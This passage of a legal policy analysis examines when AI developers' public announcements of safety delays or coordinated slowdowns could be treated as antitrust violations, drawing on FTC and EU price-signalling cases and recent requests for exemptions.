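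An older case is closer to a delayed model because it involved a cut in production. The FTC alleged that Stone Container, a maker of cardboard, planned to shut down mills temporarily and cut production by about 187,000 tons, while buying surplus stock from its competitors. Its executives said publicly and privately that this would support a price increase. The agency's analysis on GovInfo treated the shutdown as central to the invitation. The commissioners approved the settlement by four votes to one. According to the FTC, three of the majority agreed with the dissenter, Orson Swindle, that an action can't be an implied invitation if business considerations justify it, but they saw no such justification for Stone's conduct. Swindle worried that the case would discourage executives from making useful public statements.

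All three companies settled, so no court decided whether the FTC was right. The penalties in such cases are also mild. Valassis and U-Haul accepted 20-year orders not to repeat the conduct, whereas a company that violates section 1 can face criminal charges and have to pay its victims three times their losses.

### Public signals in Europe

Article 101 of the European Union's main treaty covers "concerted practices" as well as agreements. In a concerted practice, companies knowingly cooperate instead of competing, without reaching an agreement.

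In 2013 the European Commission began investigating container shipping companies that regularly published the percentage by which they planned to raise their prices. Monckton Chambers' *Commission accepts commitments regarding container freight announcements* (2016) explains the theory that each carrier could see what the others intended and adjust, because they published the increases several weeks ahead and weren't bound by them. The announcements were less useful to customers, who the Commission thought might be unable to rely on them because they were incomplete and the carriers could change their minds, according to Global Trade Magazine's *Container Carriers Commit to European Commission on Price Transparency*.

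The Commission closed the case in July 2016 without finding an infringement. Fourteen carriers promised to stop publishing such increases, and the Commission made their promises binding for three years from 7 December (European Commission, 2016). Monckton Chambers considers the case a significant departure from *Woodpulp*, a 1993 judgment in which the EU's Court of Justice was more tolerant of price announcements made to customers. Because the carriers settled, the court did not rule on the change.

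The Commission's reasoning favours announcements that are firm and useful to customers. A hospital can plan around a statement that a model will arrive on 1 March, after six more weeks of testing, but "we may slow down if conditions allow" is of little use to it and mainly informs rivals. Osgood's rule about carrying out every announced step therefore also helps a developer under competition law.

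### How a safeguard differs from a price

When competitors raise prices together, buyers pay more for the same product, but longer testing may give buyers a safer product and also protect people who never bought it. David Lawrence, a former policy director at the Justice Department's Antitrust Division, argues in Clubic's *Les géants de l'IA veulent ralentir* that agreements to prevent a catastrophe increase output and help competition. He thinks the law protects them as "ancillary restraints", limits that a legitimate joint project needs in order to work.

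Clubic also describes a contrasting European case, in which the Commission fined car manufacturers about a billion dollars. They had worked together on technology to reduce emissions, then agreed not to do better than the law required. Roger Alford, a law professor and former Antitrust Division official, thinks AI developers could face similar accusations if they agreed not to use safety measures, so an agreed cascade could be illegal. But developers can relax their safeguards one after another without an agreement. Competition law therefore wouldn't apply to an ordinary cascade, but it would make it riskier to invite rivals to reverse one.

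Agreeing on safeguards is most like agreeing on prices when the safeguard is a delay. If five developers each release their next model six weeks later, customers have fewer models to choose from in those weeks, as they would if a cartel had cut production. Good motives alone don't make such an agreement legal. In *National Society of Professional Engineers* (1978), engineers defended their ban on competitive bidding by saying that low bids would lead to unsafe buildings, and the Supreme Court refused to consider whether competition itself was dangerous. Similarly, the subscribers quoted in CBS News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal deal* say the law doesn't let competitors decide "among themselves that competition is too dangerous".

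How companies describe their cooperation can help slightly. John Bergmayer of the advocacy group Public Knowledge told Clubic that the companies had limited their options by talking about slowing down. They could have said they were developing safety procedures together, with slower releases as a consequence. This description helps only if it is true, because a court that found an agreement to delay releases would disregard it.

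### Three announcements

The risk depends on the safeguard and the wording of the announcement. The ratings in this table are rough judgements, because regulators have mostly brought these cases over prices and no court appears to have considered any of the announcements.

| Safeguard (X) | "We will do X" | "We will do X and hope others do" | "We will do X for as long as rivals do" |
|---|---|---|---|
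| Publish safety test results | Very low | Low | Low |
| Outside testing before release | Very low | Low | Moderate |
| A wait before a new model does AI research | Low | Moderate | High |
| A delayed training run or release | Low | Moderate | High |

"We will do X" is the safest wording because it doesn't invite rivals to do anything and the developer can justify X on its own merits. A regulator could still argue that the announcement was a signal, as with Stone's mills. The developer can prepare for that by recording beforehand why it is delaying and which faults it expects to find.

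A developer that says "We will do X and hope others do" invites rivals to match it but doesn't offer them a bargain. A regulator could still object to the stated hope, because U-Haul's chairman also said that competitors should follow, and the FTC has said that an invitation needn't state precise terms. But his only reason to raise rates was that Budget might too, and he threatened to lower them if it didn't. A developer that keeps its safeguard whatever its rivals do has a much better defence. Lawyers would probably still tell it to leave out "and hope others do", or to address those words to lawmakers.

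"We will do X for as long as rivals do" is the riskiest statement because, as in the Valassis offer, the developer names a step, watches for an answer and threatens to withdraw. It also undermines the developer's defence, since a company that drops a safeguard when rivals don't match it seems not to think the safeguard worthwhile for its own sake. If a rival does match it, a plaintiff can point to an offer and an acceptance. On this point, GRIT carries less risk under competition law than the conditional steps that Cold War leaders mostly preferred. Anthropic's written commitment to match its competitors if all of them can show that they are safe is also conditional, but it is vaguer than the Valassis offer and specifies no price, quantity or date.

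The outline announcement for developer A mixes these forms. Its permanent 7-day wait is the first kind. Its promise of one extra day for each comparable day from B, at published rates, is very close to the third, because A is explicitly offering to restrict its own research if B does the same. The published exchange rate makes the terms even more specific than U-Haul's 3 to 5 per cent.

A could reduce the risk by tying the extra days to what its evaluators find, or by lengthening the wait later without promising it in advance. Either change weakens GRIT by removing the promised reward. A could also ask the government to require everyone to match it, as Anthropic did in September. American law generally protects lobbying for regulation, and Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026) reports that even the subscribers don't oppose it.

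Statements in financial filings have some protection as well. In Valassis, the FTC said that it would probably not interfere with a statement that securities law requires. A listed company may have to tell investors that it is delaying a model, but it doesn't have to tell them what it would do if a rival delayed one too.

### Requests for an exemption

Amodei wrote in September that some useful forms of coordination would need government support, and asked for "a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations", which the government wouldn't have to join. Koenig (2026) reported on 7 October, in *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*, that AI companies had approached Congress and regulators about a broad exemption for a coordinated slowdown.

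OpenAI took a different position. Altman said the company didn't need to wait for an exemption or legislation before starting, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI, and Google face antitrust lawsuit*. Its chief lobbyist, Chris Lehane, said it had already been discussing safety with Anthropic and Google for several weeks and saw no need for a waiver to do so. The two companies may have had different conversations in mind, since sharing a newly discovered flaw is much easier to defend than agreeing on a date.

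David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's council of science and technology advisers, called the request a pretext for building a cartel, Clubic reports. FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson said that "everyone should be deeply suspicious" of companies that ask for regulation and an exemption together, because both could protect them from new competitors, according to The Indian Express' *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*. Aidan Gomez, co-founder of the smaller developer Cohere, objected to a few commercially aligned companies writing the rules "behind an antitrust waiver".

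These critics have a point about agreements between leading companies. Their objection is weaker when a developer slows only itself, because that gives smaller rivals time to catch up. It gets stronger again if the developer wants a promise from rivals in return.

Several officials think existing law allows enough cooperation on safety. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* quotes Jonathan Kanter, who ran the Antitrust Division under President Biden, as saying that legitimate work on safety needs no exemption because the law doesn't prohibit it. In September Stanley Woodward, then in charge of the division, offered to meet any frontier developer that had a concern. He alluded to a 2014 policy statement that companies were unlikely to break the law by sharing technical information about cyber threats. The statement covers warnings about a dangerous flaw, but not discussions about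 when to release a model.

### The position in December 2026

No exemption for AI pacing appears to be in force, and no bill before Congress appears to propose one. The National Cooperative Research and Production Act protects joint research projects, but only partially, according to Holland & Knight.

There is little official guidance. The outgoing Biden administration withdrew the general guidelines on collaboration between competitors in December 2024, according to *The "Safety" Cartel* by the newsletter writer aicentral. The Justice Department and the FTC began work on a replacement in February 2026 and were still revising it in July, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *The Prompt* (2026). They do not seem to have issued it since. The Justice Department was reportedly considering guidance on AI safety in September, but many of the competition experts on a panel in the U.S. Chamber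 of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026), published on 17 November, were still asking for guidance. Most of the panel rejected an exemption from competition law.

The signatories of the White House accord agreed to meet regularly and establish safety standards, according to Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026). This gives them many opportunities to discuss pace, but a president's approval doesn't exempt them from antitrust law. The Supreme Court held in *Socony-Vacuum* (1940) that oil companies weren't immune just because officials had known about their scheme and tolerated it.

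The FTC's current investigation of AI developers doesn't appear to concern coordination. *FTC Opens Probe of AI Giants Anthropic, OpenAI Over Consumer Risks* (Keith, 2026) reports that it focuses on potential risks to consumers, and CBS News' *FTC investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies over potential AI risks* reports that it began in the summer, before Amodei's essay. Baker Botts describes it as an inquiry into unfair or deceptive practices. The FTC used a different part of section 5 against Valassis. But the agency has given few details about the current investigation, and it could open a separate case about coordination.

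A developer that wants more certainty can describe its plan to the Justice Department and request a business review letter, which states whether the department currently intends to challenge the plan. Subscribers and state governments could still sue, although Mondaq notes that courts may find such guidance persuasive. The developer can start a 7-day wait of its own without a letter, but it would be wise to get one before promising to add an eighth day in exchange for a rival doing the same.
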